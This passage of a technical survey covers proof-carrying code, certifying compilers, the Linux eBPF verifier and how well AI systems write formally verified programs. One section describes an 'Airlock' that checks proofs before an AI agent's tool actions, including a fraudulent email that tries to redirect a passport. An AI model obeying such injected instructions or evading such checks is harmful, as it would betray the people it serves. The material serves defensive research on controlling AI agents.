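Unlike somebody verifying a fixed program, the producer can change the program. If a proof is too hard to find, the producer can insert a test that makes it easy, as in the example with r1 + 64, though the test slows the program somewhat. Even so, Necula thought that proving finished machine code safe was unlikely to work for programs of realistic size, and he suggested that compilers should produce the proofs.

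### Certifying compilers

A compiler determines the type of every variable, and it removes a safety check only after establishing why the check is unnecessary. Somebody looking only at the machine code would have to rediscover this information. A *certifying compiler* passes it on so that a prover can turn it into a formal proof.

*The Design and Implementation of a Certifying Compiler* (Necula and Lee, 1998) describes Touchstone, a certifying compiler for a safe subset of C. One example in the paper adds up the elements of an array a. The language requires a check that the index i is within the array before each access a[i], but the loop already stops when i reaches the array's length, so the compiler omits the check. To justify this, it adds the loop invariant i ≥ 0 to its output. The verification condition then requires that 0 ≤ i < length(a) at each read. The first inequality follows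 from the invariant and the second from the loop's test.

In this design the prover should always succeed on correct output, because it only has to reproduce reasoning that the compiler has already done. If the compiler mistakenly produces unsafe code, the proof fails. Only the generator and the checker have to be correct, and both are much simpler than the compiler and the prover.

On eight test programs, including a sorting routine and three image filters, Touchstone's code was on average about 10% faster than code from the GNU C compiler and about 12% slower than code from DEC's compiler. Both of those compilers omitted array checks. The proofs were on average 2.5 times the size of the code. The researchers had to add a one-line precondition to three of the programs. In two others, Touchstone could not remove all the array checks because the indices came from data that the program computed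 as it ran.

Colby, Lee and Necula (2000) did the same for Java, with a compiler that produces x86 machine code and a proof that the code respects Java's typing rules. The compiler can generate these proofs automatically because they cover properties that every program in the source language is supposed to have. A certifying compiler can show that a sorting routine never reads outside its array, but not that it sorts correctly.

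### Foundational proof-carrying code

By 2001 the generator itself had become a concern. *Foundational Proof-Carrying Code* (Appel, 2001) reports that the generator in the Java system was 23,000 lines of C. If it contained a mistake, the producer would prove the wrong formula and the receiver would check that proof. For example, if the generator forgot to require readable(a) for an unusual read instruction, any program could use that instruction to read all of memory.

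The receiver also had to trust rules about types. One rule is that if x points to a pair, the contents of x and of x + 1 have the types of the pair's two members. The system's designers had proved these rules by hand, sometimes only for a simplified version of the system, and then built them in as axioms.

Appel wanted to remove both the generator and the type rules from the trusted base, which is everything that must be correct for the verdict to mean what it says. His group at Princeton described the processor directly in higher-order logic, a system strong enough to express most of modern mathematics. In this description, an instruction is a relation between the state of the machine before it and the state after it. If r and m are the registers and memory before, and r′ and m′ are the registers and memory after, the instruction that loads register i from address r(j) + c is:

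r′(i) = m(r(j) + c) ∧ readable(r(j) + c) ∧ (∀x ≠ i. r′(x) = r(x)) ∧ m′ = m

The relation for a load instruction requires that register i receive the contents of the address, that the address be readable, and that nothing else change. If the address isn't readable, no state after the instruction satisfies the relation, so the machine has no next step. A state is safe if every state that the machine can reach from it has a next step. This definition replaces the generator, and the producer has to prove directly that the program is safe in this sense.

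The typing rules are still useful, but they are now lemmas that the producer must prove and the checker can check. A producer can therefore use a new type system without asking the receiver to adopt it. The group described a large part of the Sparc processor in about 1,600 lines of logic. They could safely leave some instructions out because the policy treats any undescribed instruction as illegal.

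*A Trustworthy Proof Checker* counts two components in the trusted base of a proof-carrying code system: the definition of safety, and a small C program that checks proofs and then loads and runs the code. The checker uses no libraries, so a person can examine all of it, even in machine language. The two components total under 2,700 lines.

In exchange, the proofs became much harder to construct, as *A Syntactic Approach to Foundational Proof-Carrying Code* also notes. In 2001 Appel's group had about 30,000 lines of machine-checked proofs and still could not handle data structures that a program modifies after creating them. The obvious definition of a type for such structures was inconsistent, a problem that had "stumped" them for more than a year. But this work only has to be done once for each type system. Compilers that preserve types down to assembly language can then supply the details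 for individual programs.

Even a small trusted base includes a description of the processor, and these descriptions are deliberately incomplete. Necula and Lee's original description leaves out caches, timing and interrupts, so a proof based on it can't rule out, for example, that a program leaks a secret through its running time.

### Proof-carrying contracts for AI agents

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) applies the idea to AI agents, programs that use a language model to choose actions such as sending emails or making payments. The agent runs inside a closed environment called the Airlock and can affect the outside world only through a fixed set of tools. Before each tool use, it must supply a proof that the action respects a contract written in advance in a formal language. The Airlock works out the statement to be proved, checks the proof, and performs the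 action only if the proof is correct.

In the paper's main example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to book a three-night trip and obtain a visa. The contract limits spending to 2,000 euros, allows the agent to send the passport only to the consulate, and requires every hotel to have a rating of at least 7 out of 10. If the agent has already spent 900 euros, it can prove that a 1,000-euro booking stays within the limit, but no such proof exists for a 1,200-euro booking because the total would be 2,100 euros. In another scene, the agent reads a fraudulent email telling it to send the passport to a different address. The Airlock doesn't detect the fraud, but it rejects the request because the address isn't on the approved list.

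The statement to be proved plays the same role as a verification condition. In place of a description of the processor, it uses a model D of each tool, which lists the states that the tool might produce. If C is the contract's requirement, the agent must prove two things for every state s that satisfies C and is consistent with what the agent can see:

for every state s′, if D allows s′ to follow from s, then C(s′)

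there is at least one state s′ that D allows to follow from s

The first condition is that the action cannot break the contract, whatever the outcome. The second is that the model allows at least one outcome. Without it, an action with no outcomes would meet the first condition trivially. A tool's designer can also use the second condition to forbid an action in certain situations, by giving it no permitted outcome there. For example, the agent can collect its fee only after proving that the bookings are complete and the consulate has granted the visa.

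The contract replaces the safety policy, and the proof still comes from a party that nobody has to trust. Necula and Lee's receiver checked a whole program once and then ran it at full speed, whereas the Airlock checks every action separately. This makes each proof smaller and lets the agent change its plans after every result, but the agent needs a new proof for every action. Ciliberto and colleagues expect language models and automatic provers to supply these proofs, which would remove the main obstacle of the 1990s.

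The world can also change while the agent is preparing a proof, such as when a hotel cancels or a price rises. The model therefore has to include changes that the agent doesn't cause, and the proof has to remain valid for a stated number of the Airlock's update cycles. If more cycles than that have passed by the time the Airlock has checked the proof, it doesn't perform the action.

The researchers prove that the contract's requirements hold throughout execution for every agent, including a malicious one, and they have formalised the theory in Lean, a proof assistant. The guarantee holds in the real world only if the models of the tools are accurate. A processor's manual specifies what an addition does, but a model of a booking service has to cover everything the service might do, including charging unexpected fees.

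Some requirements also have no formal definition. The hotel ratings in the example come from a language model that the two parties choose when they sign the contract, and its ratings count as true. If it gives a bad hotel an 8, the agent can produce a valid proof that the booking satisfies the contract.

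## What can be required of the source code itself?

Proof-carrying code requires finding a proof for each program. Many useful requirements need no such proof, because a machine can check them by reading the program text. These checks are *decidable*, meaning that a single procedure always finishes with the right yes-or-no answer for every program. By Rice's theorem, most questions about what a program does are undecidable, but questions about how its text is structured are usually easier, because a checker can go through a finite text part by part.

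### Grammars and types

The simplest requirement is that the code follow a grammar. The grammar used earlier, with only x, y, ≤ and conditionals, has no rule for producing a plus sign, so the parser rejects x + y before anyone attempts a proof.

Leaving an operation out of the grammar doesn't always prevent programs from computing it. If a grammar omits addition but allows 0 and subtraction, the search can still produce x − (0 − y), which equals x + y. The guarantee a restriction provides therefore depends on everything the grammar still allows.

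A type system works out what kind of value each part of a program produces. For example, x ≤ y is true or false, so the checker rejects (x ≤ y) + 1. It can also stop a program from using an ordinary number as a memory address. The check finishes because it applies one rule to each part of the text, without working out which branch will run. As a result, it also rejects some programs that would run without error. The program "if x ≤ x then x else (x ≤ y)" always returns x, but a standard type checker rejects it because its branches have different types, even though it accepts the equivalent program "x".

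A *refinement type* adds a logical condition to an ordinary type. *The Specification Spectrum*, an essay on specifying AI-written code, gives the example of whole numbers greater than zero. In the running example, the result's type can contain all three clauses of the specification, and the checker must decide whether each branch of a candidate meets them. An automatic procedure can settle all such questions if the conditions use only comparisons, addition and multiplication by constants. No procedure can settle them all for whole numbers if the conditions can also multiply variables together, so many refinement type systems restrict the conditions.

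*Dependent types* can refer to values. In the essay's example, the type of matrix multiplication requires the number of columns in the first matrix to equal the number of rows in the second. The checker may have to calculate to compare two types, for instance to confirm that 2 + 1 columns match 3 rows. It is guaranteed to finish only if these calculations do. Dependent types can also express full mathematical specifications, but then the program text has to contain the proof, as in the logical framework that Necula and Lee used.

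### Termination, memory and effects

No procedure can decide for every program whether it will stop, but programs of some forms always stop. If all jumps go forwards, as in Necula and Lee's packet filters, a program with n instructions runs for at most n steps. A language can also allow only loops whose number of passes is fixed in advance, or let a function call itself only with a smaller argument, such as n − 1. These rules exclude some good programs. Euclid's algorithm for the greatest common divisor of a and b repeatedly replaces the pair with b and the remainder of a divided by b. It always stops because the remainder is smaller than b, but a checker that accepts only n − 1 as a smaller argument will reject it.

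A program that is certain to stop can still run for too long. Ten nested loops with 1,000 passes each take 10³⁰ steps, so a practical rule needs a numerical limit on steps. A rule can also limit memory, which is checkable if the program has no recursion and doesn't request memory as it runs, because a checker can then add up what each function declares along every chain of calls. A limit on program length is even easier to check, but doesn't by itself exclude any particular kind of harm. Whether short programs are less likely to contain inner optimisers is a separate question.

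An *effect* is anything a program does besides returning a result, such as writing a file or sending a message. If the language provides effects only through named functions, the checker can compare every call in the text with a list of permitted functions. It then rejects the program that sends x and y to a stranger before returning the larger, as long as no permitted function can send them. It also rejects programs whose only forbidden calls would never run. The guarantee fails if a program can cause effects in some other way. For example, a program that can write anywhere in memory might overwrite the code that enforces the list.

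### How the eBPF verifier works

The Linux kernel's eBPF verifier combines several of these restrictions. *Fixing Latent Unsound Abstract Operators in the eBPF Verifier* (Shachnai, Vishwanathan and colleagues, 2024) describes it as running on billions of devices. Before a small program used for networking, monitoring or security runs inside the kernel, the verifier checks that it stops, accesses only permitted memory and calls only permitted functions. According to the kernel's documentation, *eBPF verifier*, programs that filter network sockets may be allowed to call different functions from programs that trace the kernel.

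The verifier uses *abstract interpretation*, which simulates a program on sets of possible values instead of individual ones. For each register, it records whether the register holds a number, a pointer or nothing yet. *Detecting Empty Abstractions and Pruning Dead Paths in the Linux eBPF Verifier* (Vishwanathan, Narayana and Nagarakatte, 2026) lists five descriptions of a register's possible values. Four are ranges, signed and unsigned, for the 64-bit and 32-bit values. The fifth records which bits are 0, 1 or unknown. If a register's range is 2 to 6 and its bits are 01x0, where x is unknown, the value must be 4 or 6, so the verifier can narrow the range to 4 to 6.

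An example from the documentation reads two bytes from a network packet:

| Instruction | What the verifier records |
|---|---|
| r3 := start of packet | r3 points into the packet, but no bytes are known to be safe |
| r4 := end of packet | r4 marks the end |
| r5 := r3 + 14 | r5 points 14 bytes beyond r3 |
| if r5 > r4, leave | if the program continues, the 14 bytes from r3 are safe |
| r0 := 2 bytes at r3 + 12 | bytes 12 and 13 are among the 14, so the read is safe |

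In proof-carrying code, the producer would send a proof that this read is safe. Here the kernel checks this itself by following the paths through the program. It skips the rest of a path when an earlier, accepted analysis already covers every value that could occur there. The verifier also limits the total number of instructions it analyses. A log in *bpf* (Sun, 2025), a proposal to extend the verifier, shows a limit of 1,000,000. The check always finishes because the verifier rejects any program that exceeds the limit, even if the program is safe.

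### Safe programs that the verifier rejects

*Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) gives an example of a safe program that fails verification. The program copies two stack traces, which record the functions that are running, into an 800-byte buffer. The first takes up u bytes, where u is between 0 and 800. The second starts at byte u and is at most 800 − u bytes long, so it can't go past the end of the buffer.

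The verifier determines that u and 800 − u are each between 0 and 800. It doesn't record that they always add up to 800, so it adds the two ranges, calculates that the second trace might reach byte 1,600, and rejects the program. Limiting each trace to 400 bytes would satisfy this calculation, but it would cut off longer traces that fit in the original program.

Sun's proposed eBPF Certificate Framework (BCF) returns to proof-carrying code to handle such cases. When the verifier cannot establish that an operation is safe, the kernel writes a formula describing how it could go wrong. A solver outside the kernel looks for a proof that the formula can never be true, and the kernel checks the proof. The proof for the stack traces has 33 steps and is 852 bytes long. Sun reports that the method accepts 403 of 512 programs that the verifier had rejected, and that the largest proofs, at about 8 megabytes,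 take around 3 seconds to check.

The benchmark consists of rejected programs, so it doesn't show how often programmers encounter false alarms. For *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections*, Zheng, Ji and colleagues (2026) gathered 936 reports from programmers' forums, code repositories and kernel tests, and reproduced 235 rejections. The program's source code had a bug in 191 cases. It was correct in the other 44, where the fix was in the compiler (18 cases), the environment (14) or the verifier (12). People are more likely to report puzzling rejections, so these figures don't give an overall rate either.

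The verifier's verdict can depend on details that make no difference to what a program does. In one of the compiler cases, the source code safely reads a permitted field, but when it is compiled with optimisation turned off, the verifier fails to recognise that a register holds a pointer and rejects the program. Changing a compiler option fixes the problem without any change to the source.

When the verifier rejects a safe program, the search may have to settle for one that is slower or less useful. The rejection is also less informative than a failure in counterexample-guided synthesis, where every failure comes with an input that breaks the program. A safe program has no such input. The eBPF verifier reports the instruction where its analysis stopped, but the cause may be much earlier. In Zheng and colleagues' sample, the most common message covered 28 rejections with nine different causes.

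In a test of whether language models could repair rejected programs, Qwen3.6 27B repaired 22 of 75 on the first attempt when given the verifier's raw log. It repaired 38 when it instead received a diagnosis of where the evidence of safety had been lost. A repair counted only if the new program passed both the verifier and tests of its behavior.

### Finding faults in the verifier

An unsafe program that the verifier accepts can compromise the whole kernel. *eBPF Security in the Wild* (Chen, Ming and colleagues, 2026) collects 2,766 flaws in eBPF software. It attributes 520 to the verifier, 222 to the compiler that turns accepted programs into machine code, and 1,851 to the kernel code that supports running programs. Even a perfect verifier would leave most of these flaws. The counts come mainly from records of fixes, so they don't show how many flaws an attacker could have exploited.

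Fuzzing, which runs software on many generated inputs, can find such flaws, but only about 5% of those in the collection came from reports by syzbot, an automatic system that fuzzes the kernel. *BeePL* (2025) explains that generated programs rarely exercise the verifier's more complex analyses, so fuzzers mostly find simple memory faults.

A tool called Agni looks for errors in the verifier's reasoning instead. It translates the verifier's C code for an operation into a formula and has a solver check that the tracked values always include the true result. For an operation f on numbers and the verifier's version g on sets of numbers, the condition is:

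for every x in A and every y in B, f(x, y) is in g(A, B)

For example, adding 10 to a number between 2 and 6 must give a number in the calculated range, 12 to 16. If the sum might exceed 64 bits, it could wrap round to a small number, so the verifier widens the range to include every possible value.

Shachnai and colleagues report that Agni found 27 previously unknown bugs across 16 kernel versions. Six operations were wrong on their own, but a later step corrected their errors, so no program could exploit them. When changes to that step increased Agni's running time from hours to weeks, the researchers fixed the six operations so that Agni could check each part separately. Linux developers accepted the fixes. Vishwanathan and colleagues report that by version 7.1-rc1, Agni had proved the verifier's arithmetic and jump operations sound.

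These proofs cover only branches that can run. Suppose the verifier has recorded a range of 0 to 15 for a number whose known bits show that it is exactly 15, and the program then has a branch for numbers up to 10. In that branch, an older version of the verifier narrowed the range to 0 to 10, then used the bits to raise the lower end to 15. The range 15 to 10 contains no numbers, so the branch can never run, but the verifier reset the range to all possible values and continued.

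Treating a branch that cannot run as if it could doesn't let unsafe programs through, but it can make the verifier reject safe ones because of code that never runs. In one outage, valid networking programs failed to load after a reboot, and an entire cluster of servers lost connectivity. Vishwanathan and colleagues developed a quick test for contradictions between a value's range and its possible bits. For example, if the range is 5 to 11 and the bits allow only 4 and 12, the next allowed number after 5 is 12, which is too large, so the branch cannot run. The operation that finds the next number has a formal proof and is now part of Linux.

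Checking proofs in the kernel adds risk, because even a checker small enough to inspect can be badly wrong. Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in BCF's proof checker, which is about 5,000 lines of C. For some steps, the checker accepted the stated conclusion without checking it, and one such step occurs in the 33-step proof for the stack traces. The researchers showed that forged proofs could make the kernel accept arbitrary unsafe programs.

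Keel, a replacement for BCF's checker, has machine-checked proofs that it is sound, uses memory safely, and needs time and memory at most proportional to the size of its input. In its developers' tests, Keel was 1.3 times as fast as BCF's checker, rejected the forged proofs, and accepted 16 valid proofs that the old checker had rejected. Its guarantee still relies on the C compiler and on the part of the eBPF verifier that writes the formula.

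Nobody has proved the whole verifier correct. *SafeBPF* (2024) notes that the verifier has no formal specification and that its code more than doubled in four years. *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (2024) notes that the code changes heavily with every release.

Some harmful programs also pass because the verifier doesn't check the relevant property. *Heimdall* (2026) reports nine bugs in real programs that the verifier accepts. The programs' developers have acknowledged and fixed eight of them. One program copied a fixed number of bytes for each filename, even when the name was shorter, and leaked about 4 kilobytes of neighbouring kernel memory each time. The verifier can check that the destination has enough room, but it can't determine where the filename ends.

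Other projects rely more on types. *A Flow-Sensitive Refinement Type System for Verifying eBPF Programs* (Hamza, Zavalia and colleagues, 2025) infers refinement types outside the kernel, so that only a small checker has to be trusted. *Rex* (2025) has programmers write kernel extensions in the safe part of Rust, and enforces termination and stack limits while the extensions run. *SafeBPF* objects to an earlier Rust-based proposal because that proposal would make the kernel rely on signatures from a trusted party instead of checking programs itself.

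### From typed machine code to governed effects

A *typed assembly language* adds types to the low-level instructions that a processor runs. Annotations at each place a jump can reach specify what every register must contain. For example, the start of a loop may require r1 to hold a number and r2 a pointer to a list. The checker goes through the instructions once, updating the types, and at each jump compares them with the types required at the destination. If the code uses r1 as an address while it holds a number, the check fails. The eBPF verifier has to reconstruct this information by following paths, whereas here it is included in the program.

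A theorem proved once for the language then guarantees that programs that pass the check never make an invalid memory access, so they need no further monitoring for this. But the theorem doesn't restrict what a program does with the functions it may call, so a well-typed program can still send a private file to the wrong person.

*Mechanized Foundations of Structural Governance* (McCann, 2026) applies the same idea to effects. It describes a system that runs workflows that call language models. McCann works for Mashin, the company behind the system. A program in this system can't perform effects directly. It can only issue requests, which come in 14 kinds, such as calling a model or contacting a website. An interpreter runs four checks on each request, including a permissions check, and performs it only if all four pass. If a check fails, the program stops making progress.

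McCann's main theorem is that every program run by this interpreter meets a condition called gov_safe, under which no effect occurs before a check. He verified the proof in Rocq, a proof assistant formerly called Coq. The condition is weaker than its name suggests, because any check satisfies it, even one that refuses permission, and a single check is enough for all later effects. A program that ignored a refusal and sent the data anyway would therefore meet gov_safe. The interpreter prevents this, and a separate theorem about a more detailed model of the interpreter states that a refused request causes no effect.

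Both approaches prove a single theorem that covers every program of a certain form, but they address different risks. Typed assembly language prevents a program from corrupting memory, while McCann's system controls its requests to the outside world. The second guarantee needs something like the first, because a program that could overwrite the interpreter could avoid the checks. McCann therefore assumes that there are no hidden effects and that the running system matches his model. He compared the system with the model on more than 70,000 random inputs. The 188th revealed a bug in how the system handled permissions, and after the bug was fixed there were no disagreements. These tests are good evidence that the model is accurate, but they don't prove it.

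### Why neural network weights offer little to check

A neural network is also a program, and some of its properties are easy to establish. In a standard network with a fixed number of layers, one pass always finishes, uses a known amount of memory, and has no effects besides its output. These guarantees hold for any weights (the numbers that training adjusts), so they can't show whether a network does what its developers want.

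A tiny network for the running example makes this concrete. Let relu(z) be z if z is positive and 0 otherwise, and let a, b, c and d be the weights:

output = a·x + b·relu(c·x + d·y)

With weights 1, 1, −1 and 1, the output is x + relu(y − x), which is always the larger of x and y. Changing the third weight from −1 to 0 gives x + relu(y), which equals x + y for all natural numbers. The small programming language had no plus sign, which was enough to exclude this behaviour, but here both networks have the same operations, types, length and running time.

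A checker can still impose limits on the weights. Requiring small weights, for example, limits how much the output can change when the input changes slightly. But if x and y each change by at most 1, the sizes of the weights guarantee that the first network's output changes by at most 3 and the second's by at most 2, so a stricter limit would exclude the first network, which is the correct one, before the second.

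Useful behaviour in a large model depends on billions of weights together, and no known property of their form corresponds to honesty or following instructions. McCann's system treats the language model as an opaque component with unpredictable output, and checks the resulting requests rather than the model itself.

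## How well do AI systems write programs with proofs?

A type checker or the eBPF verifier can guarantee only the general properties it was built for. To show that a program does its particular task, someone usually has to find a proof, which has been slow. *CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025) cites a figure of more than 20 person-years for seL4, an operating-system kernel with a machine-checked proof of correctness. A program search can routinely require such proofs only if a machine can find them.

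Language models have become much better at this since early 2025. A verified program consists of a specification, code and a proof, and benchmarks differ in which of these the AI has to write. All the results in this table are for Lean:

| Benchmark | AI receives | AI writes | Best score at launch | Best later score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVER (161 tasks) | a description in English | specification, code, proofs | 0.6% | 36.6% |
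| Verina, proof part (189 tasks) | specification and code | proof | 4.9% | 100%* |
| Vericoding benchmark, Lean part | specification | code and proof | 17.9% | 95.0% of a subset |
| NTP4VC (600 tasks) | a verification condition | proof | 3.0% | 99.5%* |

The scores with a star count a task as solved if the system either proves the statement or proves that it is false.

### Three benchmarks

CLEVER consists of short programming problems adapted from HumanEval, a widely used set of Python exercises. In one problem, the program must decide whether a list reads the same in both directions and has a sum of at most w. The AI first writes a formal specification from the English description, without seeing the one a person wrote, and proves the two equivalent. It then writes the code and proves that it meets the human-written specification. A problem counts as solved only if Lean accepts both proofs.

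Thakur and colleagues tried to write specifications that don't reveal the code. If the specification for the larger of two numbers were "the result equals if x ≤ y then y else x", the AI could copy this as its program, and the proof would be trivial. A specification that the result is at least x, at least y, and equal to one of them contains no program to copy. When the benchmark was released, the best systems solved 1 of its 161 problems.

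Each Verina task comes with a specification, code and unit tests. The benchmark tests how well AI systems write specifications, code and proofs, but the highest scores are for proofs alone, where the system must prove that the supplied code meets the supplied specification. Shanker announced in *Aristotle achieves SOTA 96.8% proof generation on VERINA* (December 2025) that Aristotle, a prover from the company Harmonic, had proved 160 of the 189 statements and found counterexamples to another 23. A counterexample is a correct answer, but it doesn't produce a verified program. By October 2026, Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues had proved or refuted all 189, as reported in *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026).

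The largest of the three benchmarks, presented in *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025), has 12,504 specifications in three languages. "Vericoding" means writing verified code from a formal specification, in contrast to "vibe coding" from an English request. In one task, the program adds two binary numbers given as lists of digits. The specification requires the result to contain only 0s and 1s and its value to equal the sum of the inputs' values. The AI has to write both the code and the proof, and it may change the code to make the proof easier.

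A script first looks for known tricks, such as a command that tells the verifier to assume what it should prove. The language's own verifier then checks the program. In most tasks, each model had five attempts and saw the error messages from the previous one. These were the success rates in 2025:

| Language | Best single model | At least one of nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 82.2% |
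| Verus | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 44.3% |
| Lean | 17.9% (GPT-5) | 26.8% |

The last column, which combines the results of all nine models, is relevant to program search because a search can run every model and keep any program that passes. The combined figure is meaningful here because the verifier identifies which programs meet their specifications. On most tests of AI systems, it would be misleading because nobody would know which model's answer was correct. However, in a sample of the successful results, about a quarter of the specifications were too weak or badly translated.

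Bursuc and colleagues also added an English description to the formal specification of each task taken from Verina, but this did not significantly improve the results.

### Why Dafny is easier than Lean

Verus, a verifier for Rust programs, passes most of the reasoning to an automatic solver, as Dafny does. The program "if x ≤ y then y else x" needs no written proof in Dafny because the solver can handle both cases. In Lean, the AI has to write a script of *tactics*, commands that build the proof. A short script for this program would unfold its definition, split the proof into the two cases, and call an arithmetic procedure in each.

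The difference grows when the program has a loop. *AlgoVeri* (2026) compares the same linear search, which looks through a list for a value, in all three languages. In Dafny and Verus, the AI adds hints that have no effect when the program runs. A typical hint is the invariant that the value doesn't occur in the part of the list already searched. The solver fills in the steps between the hints, whereas in Lean the tactics have to complete the whole proof.

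Automatic solving can't fully explain Dafny's higher scores, since Verus uses it too and scored much closer to Lean than to Dafny. Bursuc and colleagues point out that Dafny programs use mathematical integers, while Verus programs use Rust's machine integers, so Verus proofs must also rule out overflow. Verus is also a newer language with fewer examples for models to learn from.

Examples were very scarce at first. In *AlphaVerus*, Aggarwal, Parno and Welleck (2024) found fewer than ten public code repositories that used Verus. They had a language model translate Dafny programs into Verus, kept the translations that passed the verifier, and showed these to the model as examples. With these examples, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters solved 33% of a verified version of HumanEval. According to the paper, this was the first method to solve any of these problems.

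Bursuc and colleagues suspect that the models' training in Lean was mostly on mathematics. They also note that a person writing a Lean proof sees what remains to be proved after every step, while their models received this information only five times per task. The nine models together solved only 7.6% of one group of 603 tasks that relied on a new Lean feature, which partly explains the low average. Without this group, the combined score for Lean would have been about 33%.

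Dafny scores were already rising quickly before 2026. The best result on DafnyBench's annotation tasks rose from 68% in June 2024 to 89% in 2025, with Claude Opus 4.1.

### Giving the model tools

*Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (Yao, May 2026) repeated the vericoding test on 423 of the Lean specifications. With the original procedure and no extended reasoning, newer closed models from American companies did about as well as their predecessors. Yao then let the models work as agents that could call Lean repeatedly and search Mathlib, Lean's mathematics library. The models did much better, and kept improving as they were allowed more model calls per task. With up to 50 calls, GPT-5.4 solved 95.0% of the tasks.

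The 17.9% and 95.0% figures are not directly comparable because the subset and the budget both differ from those used in 2025. But Yao tested two procedures on the same tasks, and the results suggest that much of the earlier difficulty in Lean came from how researchers ran the models.

More attempts alone seem to help much less. In *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests*, Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues had models write code for Verina's specifications and then try up to 50 times to prove it correct, seeing Lean's error messages after each failure. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on 15.3% of the tasks and GPT-5.1 on 18.5%. For 113 of the 189 tasks, Claude's code passed every unit test, but Claude could not prove it either correct or incorrect. On VeriBench, a harder collection that includes functions from Python's standard library, each model succeeded on 1 of 153 tasks. The researchers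 limited every response to 4,096 tokens, which may have ruled out longer proofs.

Claude Opus 4.6 did far better with tools in another study, although on different tasks. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) gave every CLEVER problem to three agents, one built on Claude Opus 4.6, one on GPT-5.4 and one on Kimi K2.5. Each agent could inspect an unfinished proof in Lean, search Mathlib, and consult written advice on tactics. Given the human specifications, the Claude agent wrote code and proved it correct for 104 problems, the GPT agent for 105, and the Kimi agent for 77.

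Under CLEVER's full criterion, which also requires an equivalent specification, the numbers fell to 55, 56 and 35. Claude reached 59 after extra attempts at writing specifications. The single success at launch came from earlier models with different tools and a limit of ten minutes per problem, so better models explain only part of the increase.

Difficulty finding proofs rarely held Claude back at the specification stage. Half of the human specifications were arguably wrong, and in other cases the agent interpreted the English differently but reasonably. For example, a request for the largest number in a list doesn't specify what to return if the list is empty. When Sosso and colleagues accepted any defensible specification, Claude's success rate rose to 96.2% of the 157 feasible problems. This figure is less certain than the strict one because the agents judged which specifications were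 defensible, though the researchers inspected Claude's judgments and found them reliable.

Ganguly and colleagues went further with EasyProver, a system that runs Anthropic's Fable 5 without extra training. A main agent divides a proof among other agents, which can divide their parts again. Each agent works in a separate context and can return just a finished lemma, so its failed attempts don't fill up the main agent's memory. The hardest proofs involved more than 300 agents. At the end, an independent check confirms that the statement hasn't changed and that the proof has no gaps and uses only permitted axioms.

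Besides its result on Verina, EasyProver proved or refuted all 77 tasks in AlgoVeri, which covers classical algorithms. It also proved 588 of the 600 tasks in NTP4VC, whose verification conditions come from existing verification projects, and refuted 9. However, the researchers didn't test Fable 5 without the surrounding system, so their results don't show how much of the success is due to the model.

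### Machine arithmetic and real projects

The older benchmarks consist mostly of small, tidy functions. To get harder tasks, Ganguly and colleagues had an AI write Rust solutions to programming puzzles from the website LeetCode, then translated them into Lean with a tool called Aeneas. The Rust and Lean versions of each program had to give the same results on the test inputs. Another agent wrote statements about what each program should do. This produced 2,045 programs and 11,533 candidate statements.

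The translated programs retain many complications of real code. In the translation of the averaging program (x + y)/2, for example, x + y returns either a number or an overflow error, so a proof that the program succeeds has to show that the sum fits into 32 bits. Other operations can fail because of division by zero or an index outside an array. The translation changes an array element by constructing an updated copy of the array, and the proof has to show that the other elements stayed the same.

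EasyProver proved 52.7% of a sample of 2,000 statements, with 30 minutes for each. It proved 84.1% of the statements about edge cases but only 31.0% of those that set out a full contract for the function. The rate was 66.7% for programs that solve easy puzzles and 37.6% for those that solve hard ones. An AI wrote the statements, and random testing would not have caught every mistake. Some of the unproved statements may therefore be false, so the rate on correct statements could be higher.

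Other benchmarks use existing software projects. *P³* (2026) introduces a benchmark where the AI writes code and proofs for libraries from GitHub. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* describes Dalek Bench (2026), where the AI completes unfinished proofs in a Lean project without changing the specification. This requires finding and using definitions and lemmas from elsewhere in the project.

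VeriSoftBench also tests project-scale work. Logical Intelligence's *Aleph Prover* reports that the company's own system scored 94% on 100 of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 69% for Aristotle and 65% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. These figures come from a vendor evaluating its own product, but they suggest that AI systems can do well on more than isolated functions.

Even so, most of these tasks are tiny compared with software that people have verified. Bursuc and colleagues estimate that solutions to their tasks typically take fewer than 100 lines. A presentation by Lean (2026), the project behind the proof assistant, describes SampCert, a verified library that generates random noise to protect personal data. Amazon uses it in a commercial service, and its proofs alone take up more than 12,000 lines. A high score on short functions is weak evidence that an AI could write a program that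 large, which also needs a design whose parts can be proved separately and then combined.

### What people still have to do

Once an AI can find the proofs, the main human task is to write the specifications. For CLEVER, this took an average of 25 minutes per problem, plus 15 minutes for a colleague's review, or about 107 hours for the whole benchmark. Some specifications took more than an hour, and Thakur and colleagues still missed the errors that Sosso and colleagues found later.

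Proofs used to require much more human work. Thakur and colleagues wrote several by hand to confirm that the problems were feasible. Even for these short exercises, the correctness proofs ranged from 10 to 225 lines, and one for a practice problem took 309. EasyProver now produces proofs without human help, but this takes a lot of computation if a single proof needs hundreds of agents.

An AI can write the specifications too, as in CLEVER and the LeetCode experiment. This saves more human time, but then somebody has to check that the specifications express what the user wanted.

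### Does skill at mathematics carry over?

Much work on automated proof has focused on mathematics, partly in the hope that a system able to prove difficult theorems could also verify software. This hope is reasonable because Lean treats the claim that a program meets its specification as a theorem, and checks the proof with the same small checker it uses for mathematics. However, theorems about programs and theorems in mathematics tend to be hard for different reasons.

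A mathematical theorem is often short, uses definitions from a shared library, and needs an ingenious idea to prove. The steps in a proof about software are often routine, such as an induction on the length of a list, but the statement being proved depends on a formal description of the whole program. Most of the definitions in that description will be new, and there may be too many for a language model to process at once. Skill at finding ingenious ideas may not help much with that many new definitions.

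Programmers also revise their specifications as they try things out, and each revision may require new proofs. Mathematicians need a theorem proved only once, and they can wait days or weeks for an important one. A prover that takes hours could therefore be very useful in mathematics but too slow for everyday programming.

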